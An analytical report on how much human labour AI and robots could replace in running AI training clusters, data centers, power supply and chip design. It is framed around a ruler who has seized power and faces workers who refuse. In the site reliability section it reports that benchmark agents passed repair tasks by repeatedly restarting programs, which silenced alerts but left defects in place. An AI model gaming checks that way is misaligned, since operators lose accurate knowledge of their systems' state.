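Security work fits this pattern less well, since passing tests cannot prove that a program has no security holes. Bun's team has put the new code through 11 rounds of AI security review. It also runs a tool that continuously feeds the program strange inputs, 100 billion so far, and has Claude write a fix for each failure. This has led to about 15 fixes, which people review. But the tool detects crashes, and a hole that lets an intruder read someone else's password may not cause one. Anthropic says that in the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious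 vulnerabilities in important software, and that people could not patch them fast enough. Each patch has to close the hole without breaking whatever depends on the faulty code, and someone has to get it installed. Diagnosing a fault in a live training run also has no fixed score.

New hardware could give engineers more leverage, because each new generation of chips makes old kernels obsolete. Meta's engineers put the cycle at 12 to 18 months. A missing kernel can do more damage than a slow one, because if a new chip can't run one of the 200 or so steps that prepare data for Meta's models, the company may have to run those steps on separate machines or delay the model. In one case, moving the steps to separate machines raised the response time of the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds. The system has to answer within 100 milliseconds.

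An AI writing kernels for a new chip can check that they are correct by comparing their results with those of the same operation on an old chip. It has no similar check for speed, because nobody yet knows how fast a good kernel on the new chip should be. If the chip's design is secret, the AI also can't have learned it from training data. KernelEvolve gets around this with a store of hardware notes, and on Meta's own chips it produced kernels that the models alone presumably could not have written. Somebody who knows the chip has to supply the facts in those notes, so a ruler with good documentation might manage without most of his kernel writers, but he would still need the chip's designers to tell him or his AI how the next chip works.

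## AI that keeps training runs and services working

A fault in a live system can't wait weeks, as work on a new kernel can, so on-call engineers take turns answering alerts day and night. Companies often call this job site reliability engineering (SRE). Without these engineers, the models would keep running only until the first fault that ordinary software couldn't fix by itself.

### What an on-call engineer does

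An on-call engineer notices a fault, finds its cause, repairs it or routes around it, and confirms that the system has recovered. Even noticing the fault can be hard. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a stream of alerts, many of them noise or repeats, from which the engineer has to work out whether anything is wrong, which symptoms are related and what has changed. The engineer then decides whether to undo a recent change, alter a setting or correct the code, while the service is still broken for customers.

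A service such as a chatbot runs as many copies, so if one fails, engineers can send its users to the others. In a training run, thousands of chips share one calculation and wait for each other's results, so a single broken chip can stop the whole job. The training software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model. After a failure, an engineer or a program removes the faulty machine from the job and restarts training from the last checkpoint. A technician can replace the broken part later.

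### Two training runs from before AI agents

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3, on 992 GPUs between November 2021 and January 2022. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the on-call engineers' full 114-page logbook, which would show how much human work the training had taken.

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts of a training run in two months. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. More than 100 machines were removed in all, far more than the number of manual restarts, so the researchers estimated that software had restarted the run on its own more than 70 times. That would mean people handled about a third of the restarts.

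The model itself also became unstable. Its loss, the measure of its errors, sometimes shot up instead of falling. The engineers found they could usually rescue the run by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step. They also had to learn which checkpoints were still healthy enough to restart from. At one point they switched to a different training algorithm, saw progress stall and switched back. *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the run, estimates that the job was computing only 52% to 59% of the time.

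In 2024, Meta described training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs, with software doing nearly all the work of keeping the run going. The run stopped 466 times in a 54-day period. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, mostly for automated maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. The run spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and Meta reported few loss spikes and no need to intervene to correct instability.

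| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of machines | 32 | 8% |
| Other parts of the machines | 21 | 5% |
| Unknown (communication timeouts) | 7 | 2% |

Meta's text gives the GPU share as 58.7%, but its counts work out to 64%. The counts are probably right, because they add up to 419, while Meta's percentages add up to only about 95%.

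None of this automation needed a language model. Meta's software, for example, recorded every exchange between the chips and automatically ended any that stalled. The improvement since OPT is probably smaller than it looks, because "significant manual intervention" implies more human work than a manual restart. The three cases also leave out the work Llama 3's engineers did on faulty chips that kept running slowly instead of failing. One such chip could hold back thousands of others. Meta's tools produced a short list of suspect chips, which engineers then investigated.

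Three cases in 54 days is one every 18 days, so such a run might have lasted roughly that long unattended if it had enough spare machines. At the same failure rate per chip, a larger job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour and need an engineer about every three days, unless the automation had improved.

### Finding the cause

To replace the engineer in the remaining cases, AI would have to diagnose faults that ordinary software can't. Researchers test this by giving agents a broken online service, or records from one. Many of the test services run on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across large numbers of machines.

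The OpenRCA benchmark (2025) tests only whether a model can find the cause of a failure, using records from a bank, a telecom company and an online marketplace. Half an hour of these records takes up about 2 gigabytes, far more than a model can read at once, so an agent has to write programs to search them. Claude 3.5, the best model in the original tests, solved about 11% of the cases. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's agent often failed to look at all the files and tended to blame the first anomaly it detected.

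IBM's benchmark, *ITBench* (2025), also required agents to repair the fault. GPT-4o, the best model tested, found the cause in 13.8% of the operations scenarios and repaired the fault in 11.4%. No model repaired the fault in any of the hard scenarios.

In May 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and IBM released a new version of the benchmark that tests only diagnosis. An agent gets a snapshot of a failed system and must list the components that caused the failure. In one task, the cause was a network rule that blocked the customer-facing part of an online shop. An agent scores zero if it misses any true cause, and it loses points for naming components that did not contribute. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 47%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026). By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. OpenAI's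 newer GPT-6 Astra needed the fewest steps per task but did not make the top three.

### Repairing without knowing the cause

*AIOpsLab* (2025) introduced a benchmark with separate tasks for detecting, locating, explaining and repairing faults. *AOI* (2026) reports scores on 86 of these tasks. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, solved 14.7% with the benchmark's standard agent software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 57.0%. Sonnet repaired the fault in 10 of 13 repair tasks but explained it in only 2 of 13 explanation tasks. *AOI* attributes this gap to pattern matching, since restarting a program, adding copies of it or undoing the last change fixes many faults whatever their cause.

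In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) found the same habit in newer agents. They built 90 problems on live systems and added harmless disturbances to some runs to distract the agents. The best success rates were 73% for diagnosis and 79% for repair, but no agent did both in more than 61% of attempts. Depending on the agent, agents repaired the fault in 68% to 89% of cases after a correct diagnosis, and still did so in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. Some benchmarks reward this. In ITBench, agents could pass 8 of 18 repair tasks by repeatedly restarting programs, which silenced the alert but left the defect in place.

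A ruler who only needs the service to stay up might accept such repairs for a while, but the defect remains and may cause another failure. Restarting a program also doesn't fix a fault in the hardware it runs on. In one SREGym problem, a disk returned occasional errors, and every agent blamed the application's code without checking the disk. That is worrying for AI clusters, where hardware causes most interruptions. But ordinary software handled almost all of the interruptions in the Llama 3 run, so missing a hardware fault would matter mainly when the usual hardware checks find nothing.

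### Many faults at once

Real faults overlap, and nobody tells the engineer when one begins. Tian and colleagues tried to reproduce these conditions in September 2026 with a program that introduced about 60 faults in an hour into a running service, such as an online shop or a train-ticket system. About six faults were active at any time. Some came from code changes that looked reasonable and had passed the service's own tests. The AI agent could check the alerts and act every two minutes. The program removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and a repair counted only if the agent finished it before then.

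The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and almost all of its points came from grouping alerts correctly and finding causes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The method that reached 2.4% was a fixed set of rules with no AI, and it also came second overall. With the open model Kimi K2.5, four of the nine AI methods degraded the service by 24% to 50% more than doing nothing would have. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, eight of the nine did better than doing nothing.

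The test is deliberately harsher than a normal hour at work, and Tian and colleagues did not test human engineers on it for comparison. They also spent less than $8 on each run and did not use the strongest models. One agent that had fully handled none of the 60 managed a sixth of them when each run had only five faults.

| Test | Agent or model | Found the cause | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
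| ITBench, 2025 | GPT-4o | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| AIOpsLab, reported 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.4% | 76.9% |
| SREGym, May 2026 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| ITBench-AA, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | Diagnosis only |
| ITBench-AA, November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | Diagnosis only |
| SRE-Marathon, September 2026 | Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 | 49.1% | 1.7% |

The rows use different tasks and scoring rules, so only the two ITBench-AA scores are directly comparable.

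Researchers disagree about how much a better model would help. *EviRCA* (2026) cites studies in which weaker and stronger models largely failed in the same ways, and attributes this to the design of the agents. *AOI* supports this view, since better software around the same model, GPT-4o-mini, raised its score from 14.7% to 58.1%. But when Clark and colleagues replaced Kimi K2.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside one agent, the share of problems it both diagnosed and repaired rose from 27% to 55%. The model and the agent's design probably both matter, and a company can improve both while it still has engineers.

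All of these tests use ordinary online services, not training clusters. A walkout would also change which faults occur. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of serious incidents. A company that stopped changing its software would presumably have fewer such incidents.

### What operators say about agents in production

In November 2026, Nvidia (2026) described the agents that help run its own clusters of AI chips. An engineer asks a question in a chat window, and a central agent passes it to specialist agents for failed jobs, hardware, monitoring data or Kubernetes. The agents detect failures, trace them across the layers of the system and recommend what to do. Nvidia wanted to spare engineers from checking each layer separately when training slows down.

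It is less clear how often the agents act on their recommendations. A diagram in Nvidia's post includes running commands to fix a problem, but the AI-generated summary at the top of the post mentions "read-only investigation to build trust" and engineers who review the evidence before acting. If the summary is accurate, the agents mostly help with diagnosis and leave repair decisions to people. That is cautious, since the benchmarks suggest that agents sometimes do damage.

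Some vendors let their agents fix problems without human approval. Itiel Shwartz, co-founder of Komodor, which sells tools for managing Kubernetes, said its product resolves about 30% of cases this way and informs a human only afterwards, according to TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*. The figure is the company's own and probably includes many easy cases, because the article's examples are restarts, rollbacks and adding capacity. The agent passes a case to people when it isn't confident enough. Shwartz also said that agents get worse and start making things up when they receive too much data.

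*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends giving agents more authority only after tests show that they can restore a system at that level of authority without unacceptable side effects. Engineers might run those tests. A ruler who lost those engineers could still give the agents full authority, but would then find out how good they were during real outages.

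### The faults in Claude in August 2025

In the benchmarks, something has visibly broken, but an AI service can also fail by giving slightly worse answers. In September 2025, Anthropic published an engineering postmortem on three bugs that had degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks.

On August 5, the first bug started sending a small share of requests for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a different configuration. A routine change on August 29 misdirected more requests, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into Claude's English answers. The third was a hidden error in the compiler for Google's chips, which sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the model's options.

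The servers were still answering requests, and Anthropic's regular quality tests did not catch the damage. Engineers learned of it mainly from users' complaints, which were confusing because the three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different kinds of chips. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations.

The engineers needed the most judgment to decide that scattered complaints pointed to more than one real fault. Much of the repair after that was routine, such as correcting the routing and undoing changes. For the compiler error, they replaced a fast approximate calculation with a slower exact one, because they cared more about the quality of the answers than about speed.

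AI could probably do much of the complaint sorting now. But if an agent had been running on Claude that August, its own requests might have gone to one of the faulty servers, and the fault it was investigating would have affected its reasoning.

### Agents that run on the cluster they repair

A total outage makes this problem worse, because agents that run on the failed cluster stop working too. Nvidia's system faces this risk because its agents run as an application on Kubernetes and their models run on the company's own chips. Hosting the models itself protects Nvidia's agents from a supplier withdrawing its service. But if the part of Kubernetes that manages the cluster fails, or the model stops responding, the engineers may lose their assistant when they need it most.

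Kirgis and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when their agents could not repair OpenClaw, the software the agents ran on. Nvidia's agents also run on OpenClaw.

The obvious precaution is to keep a standby agent somewhere else, and it could be small. The system in *AOI* used an open model, Qwen3-14B, on only two GPUs and solved 38.6% of the AIOpsLab tasks on an average attempt. Such an agent would be much less capable than the main agents, but a company could keep several in different buildings at little cost.

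A standby agent helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original. If both agents log in through the same identity service, a fault there locks out both. If both run the same software version, one bad update can break them together. Renting a competitor's model avoids many shared faults, but the competitor can refuse service, and a ruler who has just seized power can't rule that out.

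### Restarting from nothing

A total outage took Facebook off the internet for about six hours on October 4, 2021. During routine maintenance, a command cut the connections between all of its data centers, and a bug in the tool that should have blocked the command let it through. The outage disabled the internal tools that engineers would normally have used to investigate, so Facebook had to send people to the data centers, where security measures slowed them down.

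Engineers could not switch everything back on at once. Power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centers, and restoring it suddenly might have damaged electrical systems and overloaded other parts of the service. Meta had the same problem when training Llama 3, because thousands of chips starting or stopping together could change the cluster's power use by tens of megawatts within moments.

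After a full shutdown, operators have to restore systems in order. Power and cooling come first, then the network, then the storage that holds the models and the service that checks who may log in. The scheduler can start only when the machines can find each other and read its settings, and the models come near the end. Some of these systems often depend on each other. For example, the login service may need the network while the network equipment needs a login. Engineers then bypass the normal means of access, for instance by plugging a cable directly into a router and using a password kept on paper.

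Returning users can bring the service down again. Programs usually retry requests that get no answer, and if enough of them retry at once, the requests can keep an otherwise healthy system overloaded. SREGym includes failures of this type, in which the system stays down after the original trigger has gone. None of the agents identified both interacting causes. Operators can avoid the overload by letting traffic back in gradually, but they have to know in advance to do this.

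AI could do much of a restart remotely, by working through a written procedure or telling a person at the site what to do. But it can't begin until a model is running on a machine that survived the outage and has a connection to the equipment and valid credentials. Ordinary scripts can handle part of the restart, though they break when someone changes the system without updating them. Engineers who refuse to work may be the only people who know the emergency passwords or remember which step in the written procedure is out of date. A ruler could find this out only by rehearsing a full restart before the engineers leave, which requires deliberately switching the service off.

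## Physical work in data centers and power supply

In August 2023, a dip in grid voltage knocked out cooling units at a Microsoft data center in Sydney. Too few people were on site to restart them in time, so an automated system shut down servers before they could overheat, according to DCD's *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics*. Microsoft found in its review that three people had been on the night shift, and it raised the number to seven. An engineer or an AI agent elsewhere could have seen the alarms, but someone on site had to restart the units by hand.

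Software that restarted the units automatically would also have worked, and Microsoft said afterwards that it was looking at ways to improve its automation. Data center owners can remove some of their dependence on people by changing a facility's design, without using robots.

### Jobs in a running data center

Much of a network technician's work follows a fixed routine. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes this routine in Microsoft's data centers. When a link fails, the technician pulls out the transceiver (the plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light), waits a few seconds and pushes it back in, which often fixes the link. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the module and the end of the fiber cable. If that doesn't work, the technician replaces the module and the cable, and as a last step replaces the network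 card or the switch. Most repairs take days, and only urgent ones happen within hours.

A person with a camera and an earpiece could probably do the first step by following an AI's instructions. Cleaning is harder because one connector may hold eight or more fibers, and the technician has to inspect each one. Reaching into a crowded rack can also disturb neighboring cables and interrupt other links, which a novice would presumably do more often.

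The last column of this table is a judgment based on what each job involves, because there seems to be no published trial of novices maintaining a data center under AI direction.

| Job | Skill or license | Could an AI-directed novice do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping servers | Short training; liquid-cooled machines also have coolant hoses | Probably |
| Swapping cables and optics | Short training, steady hands | Probably, but slowly in crowded racks |
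| Repairing leaks in liquid cooling | Pipefitter or mechanic | Could close a valve, but probably not mend the pipework |
| Electrical switching | Electrician, usually licensed | No |
| Maintaining batteries and generators | Electrician or diesel mechanic, often from the manufacturer | Refueling and simple checks |
| Maintaining chillers | Refrigeration technician, usually certified | Restarts and simple checks |
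| Guarding the site | Little | Yes, though the ruler would have to trust them |

Workers' skill matters more here than their licenses. A ruler could suspend the licensing rules, but a novice who opens the wrong high-voltage switch can black out the building or cause an electrical explosion that could kill anyone nearby.

Data centers also fail most often in their electrical equipment. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, surveyed more than 800 owners and operators in April and May 2026. Of the 85 who gave the cause of a recent damaging outage, 56% named power (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*). Uptime does not count grid failures as a cause, since a data center should be able to keep running through them. The usual causes are on-site failures in backup batteries, generators, and the switches that transfer the load to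 another supply.

Most operators would let AI monitor this equipment, but fewer would let it make changes. In the survey, 71% would trust a well-trained AI to analyze sensor data or rank alarms, 31% would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, and 16% would let it reconfigure mechanical and electrical equipment. These answers measure trust, and few operators have used AI made for data centers.

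Some monitoring work has already moved off site. About 11% of advertisements for data center technicians and engineers offered remote work in 2025, up from 6% a year earlier, according to IT Brew's *How automation is changing the human element in data centers*. An AI could take over a remote job more easily than one that requires physical tools.

### People per megawatt

Large AI data centers employ few people for their size. Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana should offer 1,000 permanent jobs, according to Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs*. Meta has said that Hyperion will start at about 2 gigawatts and could grow to 5. A staff of 1,000 would be 0.5 people per megawatt at 2 gigawatts and 0.2 at 5. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so if everyone worked shifts, about 200 would be there at any moment. Most would probably work by day,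 leaving fewer at night.

Job forecasts like this one are uncertain. An analysis by Data Centre Geeks, cited in Information Age, found that AI data centers typically employ 15 to 300 people, or one for every $33 million invested. At that rate, a planned campus in Queensland would need about 700 people, but its backers promise 1,400. Developers who want a permit have a reason to promise jobs. Counts also differ in whether they include contractors, such as the technicians a generator maker sends twice a year.

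A ruler could replace a group as small as a few hundred people, if replacements exist. In 2026, 53% of operators in the Uptime survey had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% the year before. The share reporting a shortage of electrical skills rose from 25% in 2023 to 38%, the same share that reported a shortage of junior operations staff. Electricians are therefore in a strong position to refuse, because other employers want them and an AI can't easily talk a novice through their work.

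### Robots at Meta and Microsoft

Meta has tried robots on several of the simpler jobs. Since June 2025, it has been testing a pair of two-armed robots from the startup Watney Robotics on network cables in Altoona, Iowa, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's reporting. The robots work under supervision and are slower than technicians. At Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, machines from ABB remove and reinsert components. Meta is also testing a robotic arm from Kinova that switches servers off and on.

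Robots already move heavy racks and track inventory at several Meta sites. But the inventory robots struggle with corners and cables, and their grayscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Workers have to carry some robots between buildings. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that workers also complain about the time robots spend charging.

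One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping system, which Meta does not yet have, could remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. Later reports exaggerated this estimate into a forecast for technicians in general. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that after many pilots and demonstrations there was "no provable working solution."

Microsoft's researchers have concentrated on routine network maintenance. One of their robots slides a slim gripper between cables to grasp a transceiver. Another separates the transceiver from its cable, inspects and cleans both, and reconnects them. It inspects eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and asks for human help if it can't get them clean.

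Hong and colleagues grade data center automation from level 0, where technicians do everything, to level 4, where every repair happens without human supervision. Their own robots were between level 2, supervised work on special tasks, and level 3, whole tasks with little supervision. They wrote in 2024 that running an entire data center this way was "many years away."

Dense cabling is the main obstacle. One rack can hold hundreds of fiber cables, which hide the ports and bend unpredictably when touched. In *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*, Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues built a robotic system for moderate clutter, with a single row of cables and some free space. The robot photographs the cables, builds a 3D model of them and plans a path that pushes some aside.

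A newer Microsoft robot removed and replaced every connector on a switch from Nvidia's GB200 system, and the company's *CRAFT* project page reports high success rates. But Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not equipped for the intensive cabling of the GB300, the next version of that system. Both claims could be true, because cabling a full rack is harder than handling one switch.

In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Analog Devices trained a robot arm to unplug a fiber connector, brush it on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The robot learned each step from about 100 demonstrations by a person controlling it remotely. The best version managed both the grasp and the insertion in 76% of 48 trials, compared with 36% for a version with a single camera. With so few trials, the best version's true rate could plausibly be from 62%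 to 86%. All the other ports on the board were empty, so the robot had no neighboring cables to disturb.

| Robot | Equipment and task | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Watney, at Meta | Swapping network cables | Supervised, slower than technicians |
| Kinova arm, at Meta | Switching servers off and on | No figure |
| ABB, at Meta | Reseating components | No figure |
| Microsoft's gripper | Reseating transceivers | High in moderate clutter |
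| Microsoft's cleaning unit | Cleaning transceivers and fiber ends | Calls a person when cleaning fails |
| Microsoft's connector robot | Replacing all connectors on a GB200 switch | "High", no figure |
| Analog Devices' arm | Cleaning one connector on a test board | 76% |

Watney claims in a job advertisement that the largest cloud companies already use its robots. The job is for a technician with at least two years of electromechanical experience to help keep the robots running around the clock. For now, the robots make data centers depend on a new kind of skilled worker, though one technician may look after many robots.

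Robots could eventually repair each other. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes how this could work in space, where sending a person is the last resort. Mobile robots would bring parts to fixed arms, and the arms would repair the mobile robots. If each of four robots works 95% of the time and any two can handle a critical repair, at least two are available 99.95% of the time. The calculation assumes that the robots fail independently. If one bad software update stopped all four for 1% of the time, availability would fall to about 99%, and extra robots running the same software would not help.

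### Designs that avoid repair

An owner can also build a data center that needs few repairs. In 2018, Microsoft's Project Natick sealed 855 servers in a steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen and sank it off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Nobody touched them for two years. Six (0.7%) failed, while 8 of 135 servers (5.9%) failed in a comparison group on land. Microsoft thought the failure rate was lower underwater because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and nobody was there to bump into the equipment.

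With only 14 failures, the exact ratio is uncertain, though a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Microsoft has since ended the project. Its servers were also ordinary ones, which an operator can leave in place when they fail. In a GPU cluster, a single failed link or memory module can take a significant part of the system offline. Hong and colleagues consider a spare for every link or module impractical because of the cost and energy.

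Meta's Llama 3 training run had 268 GPU faults in 54 days, which suggests how quickly a cluster might shrink without repairs. If each fault had permanently disabled one of the roughly 2,000 machines, half of them would have been gone in about nine months, provided power and cooling held. The real loss would be much slower, because many GPU faults clear after a restart.

Power and cooling depend on far fewer machines. In the Uptime survey, 44% of operators most commonly had two complete sets of power equipment, and another 40% had one spare unit. The spare protects the site from the first failure, but if nobody repairs the failed unit, the next failure can shut the site down.

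Designing data centers for robots could make it harder for people to step in. Hong and colleagues expect that a fully automated data center would not need to leave room for humans, so its owner could pack the equipment more tightly. If the robots then stopped working, a ruler might not be able to send in novices with earpieces, because they might not fit between the racks.

### Building a data center

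Building a data center takes many more people than running it. Information Age puts Hyperion's construction workforce at 7,500, more than seven times its permanent staff. Crane operators and concrete crews put up the buildings, electricians install transformers and switchgear, and pipefitters and welders lay the cooling loops. Commissioning engineers then test everything under load before the servers arrive.

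An AI could direct novices in carrying, fastening and much of the cable pulling. Joining high-voltage cables or welding pressurized pipe takes years of practice, and a bad joint may fail months later. Some robots already do repetitive work on concrete floors and record the location, depth and torque, according to Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations*. But Meta says it needs more workers, and it has launched programs to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year.

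### Power plants, grids and fuel

When a site loses outside power, batteries carry the load until diesel generators start. A site drawing 100 megawatts would burn roughly 600,000 liters of diesel a day, or about 18 tanker loads. Operators typically store enough for a day or two, so if truck drivers refused to deliver, a site running on its generators would stop within days.

Data centers usually get their electricity from the grid. Power plant operators start, stop and monitor the generators. Grid controllers keep supply equal to demand from second to second. Software makes most of the adjustments, but people decide what to do when a major line or plant fails. Line crews, who usually complete an apprenticeship of about four years, repair the wires and transformers. Pipeline controllers keep gas moving to the plants that burn it.

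Gas plants keep almost no fuel on site, so they stop soon after pipeline deliveries do. Coal plants usually have weeks of fuel, and a nuclear reactor runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, though it always needs licensed operators in the control room. If line crews walked out in calm weather, customers might not notice until the next storm.

Hyperion will get its electricity from a utility, Entergy, which is building three gas-fired plants to serve it. The regional grid also connects the site to many other plants, so the staff of one plant could not easily black it out. But Entergy could disconnect the whole site by opening a few circuit breakers, and in an emergency the regional grid operator could order the site to use less power.

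The AI company xAI ran its first large data center, in Memphis, partly on its own gas turbines while it waited for a bigger grid connection. A company with its own turbines employs or contracts the plant's operators, and a few dozen people can run a plant of several hundred megawatts. The utility can't cut off a site that has no grid connection, but the pipeline company can cut off its gas, and without stored fuel the turbines would stop almost at once. The site's operators also have more leverage, because no other plant can make up for lost output.

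A chief executive who seized power inside a company would be vulnerable if a utility or pipeline company refused to serve it. A head of state could order these companies to keep operating and put soldiers in the control room, but the soldiers might not know how to run it. In May 1974, power workers in Northern Ireland cut the electricity supply during a strike against a new government shared by Protestants and Catholics. The British army concluded that it could not run the power stations without the engineers, and the government collapsed after two weeks. Roadblocks and intimidation also helped the strikers. Power workers can therefore use the leverage they would have over a usurper to bring down a lawful government too.

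A general blackout would hit hospitals and the strikers' own families, and could turn the public against the strikers. Disconnecting a single data center would harm far fewer people, so grid workers could more easily carry out that threat. The ruler would probably respond by building turbines on site, but would then depend on the companies that make them. A large gas turbine typically needs a major inspection after about 25,000 hours of running, or nearly three years. Specialists, often from the manufacturer, then open it and replace worn blades, which the data center's own staff can't make.

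## Human work in chip design, fabrication and equipment service

Designing and making a new AI accelerator, a package that combines a processor with stacks of fast memory, takes two or three years. The people involved work for many companies, including the designer, the fab, the memory makers and the toolmakers that service the fab's machines. AI has taken over far more of the design work, which people do on computers, than of the work inside the fab.

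### How engineers design a chip

Architects first decide how many processing units the chip will have and how data will move between them. Engineers turn that plan into code, usually in a language called Verilog, which describes what the circuits do at each tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers test the code in simulation. Physical designers then use software to turn the code into a layout, which gives the exact position of every transistor and wire. At tape-out, the company sends the layout to the fab, which uses it to make masks, the stencils for printing the circuit.

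*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of a leading-edge chip at well over $400 million and the time at 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. Verification often accounts for more than half of the cost, because companies can't patch a chip after making it. A new set of masks for the most advanced process costs more than $30 million. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 industry study in which verification teams averaged over 14 engineers at their peak and design teams about 12. The designers also spent half their time on verification, so it took up the work of about 20 of the 26 engineers.

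### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip does one step of chip layout. It places macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes how a neural network puts the macros on a grid one at a time and ordinary software arranges the smaller circuits around them. The system scores the result on wire length, circuit density and wiring congestion, and the network learns by trial and error to improve the score. In 2021, Google's researchers wrote in *Nature* that the method matched or beat human experts in under six hours.

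Other researchers at Google disputed this in 2022, claiming better results from simulated annealing, a much older search method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the good ones. A university team reached a similar conclusion in 2023. One of its members, Andrew Kahng, had written the *Nature* commentary praising Google's paper. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported that in September the journal warned readers that the paper's performance claims were in question and pulled his commentary.

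Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Kahng's team had not trained the system on other chips first and had given it too little computing power. Google said *Nature* finished its investigation in April 2024 "entirely in our favor" and removed the warning in September, Data Center Dynamics reported. Igor Markov, another critic, answered that Google had addressed none of the major concerns.

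Cheng and colleagues then repeated their tests with Google's pre-trained version of AlphaChip, about ten times as many data-collection jobs and twice the training Google had suggested. Simulated annealing and human experts still outperformed it, using far less computing power. As of November 2025, the data and code behind the *Nature* paper were still not fully public. Patrick Madden, a chip design researcher, told Communications of the ACM he was puzzled that Google did not run the public benchmarks itself.

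Google says it has used AlphaChip in three further generations of its AI processors, for a larger share of the blocks each time, and in its Axion processors for data centers. Google's continued use of the tool suggests that it doesn't make the chips worse, but doesn't prove that it is better than the alternatives. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes that Google has shared no detailed progress since 2024. The dispute makes little difference to whether this step needs people, because either AlphaChip or older software can place the macros, whichever side is right.

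### Chips that AI designed

AI now writes short pieces of hardware code well. In March 2026, *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) reported that frontier models still scored relatively low on CVDP, a benchmark of writing, debugging and verifying Verilog. A month later, *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) reported that its system of several cooperating agents scored 94.7% on 302 of those problems in a single run. In September, *BEHAVE* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra solved 95.7% to 99.4% of the problems in three existing benchmarks and 85.0% in a harder new one. However, all of these problems have reference answers, which don't exist for a new chip.

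Krishna and colleagues at the startup Verkor had an AI agent design a simple but complete processor from a 219-word description. In twelve hours the agent wrote the code, tested it and produced a layout. The processor would be about as fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2011. Verkor has only simulated it, as Kundu points out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, and its layout follows an academic model of a manufacturing process that no fab runs.

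The agent also made mistakes that a hardware engineer would not. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit, as if the chip ran its code line by line. When the description didn't include a limit on clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes designed a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced architects would still have to guide such systems.

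Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reported that an improved agent had designed an accelerator for language models in 80 hours, given a research paper and a page of instructions. The agent chose the architecture itself and found a bug in its own exponential function. The design would cover an estimated 5.7 square millimeters, compared with about 800 for the largest AI processors. The main bottleneck was now the time people needed to review the agent's work.

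Another startup, Architect Labs, says its AI wrote and verified the logic of a chip named Redwood in under two weeks, after two human architects had written the specification. In November 2026, the company claimed that its AI had also invented the architecture of a processor named Frostbite. In simulation, Frostbite delivered 4.59 times as much performance per watt as a conventional processor core, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. It delivered 3.83 times as much on the 15 programs that the company had kept out of the tuning. Architect Labs would not name the processor it used for comparison.

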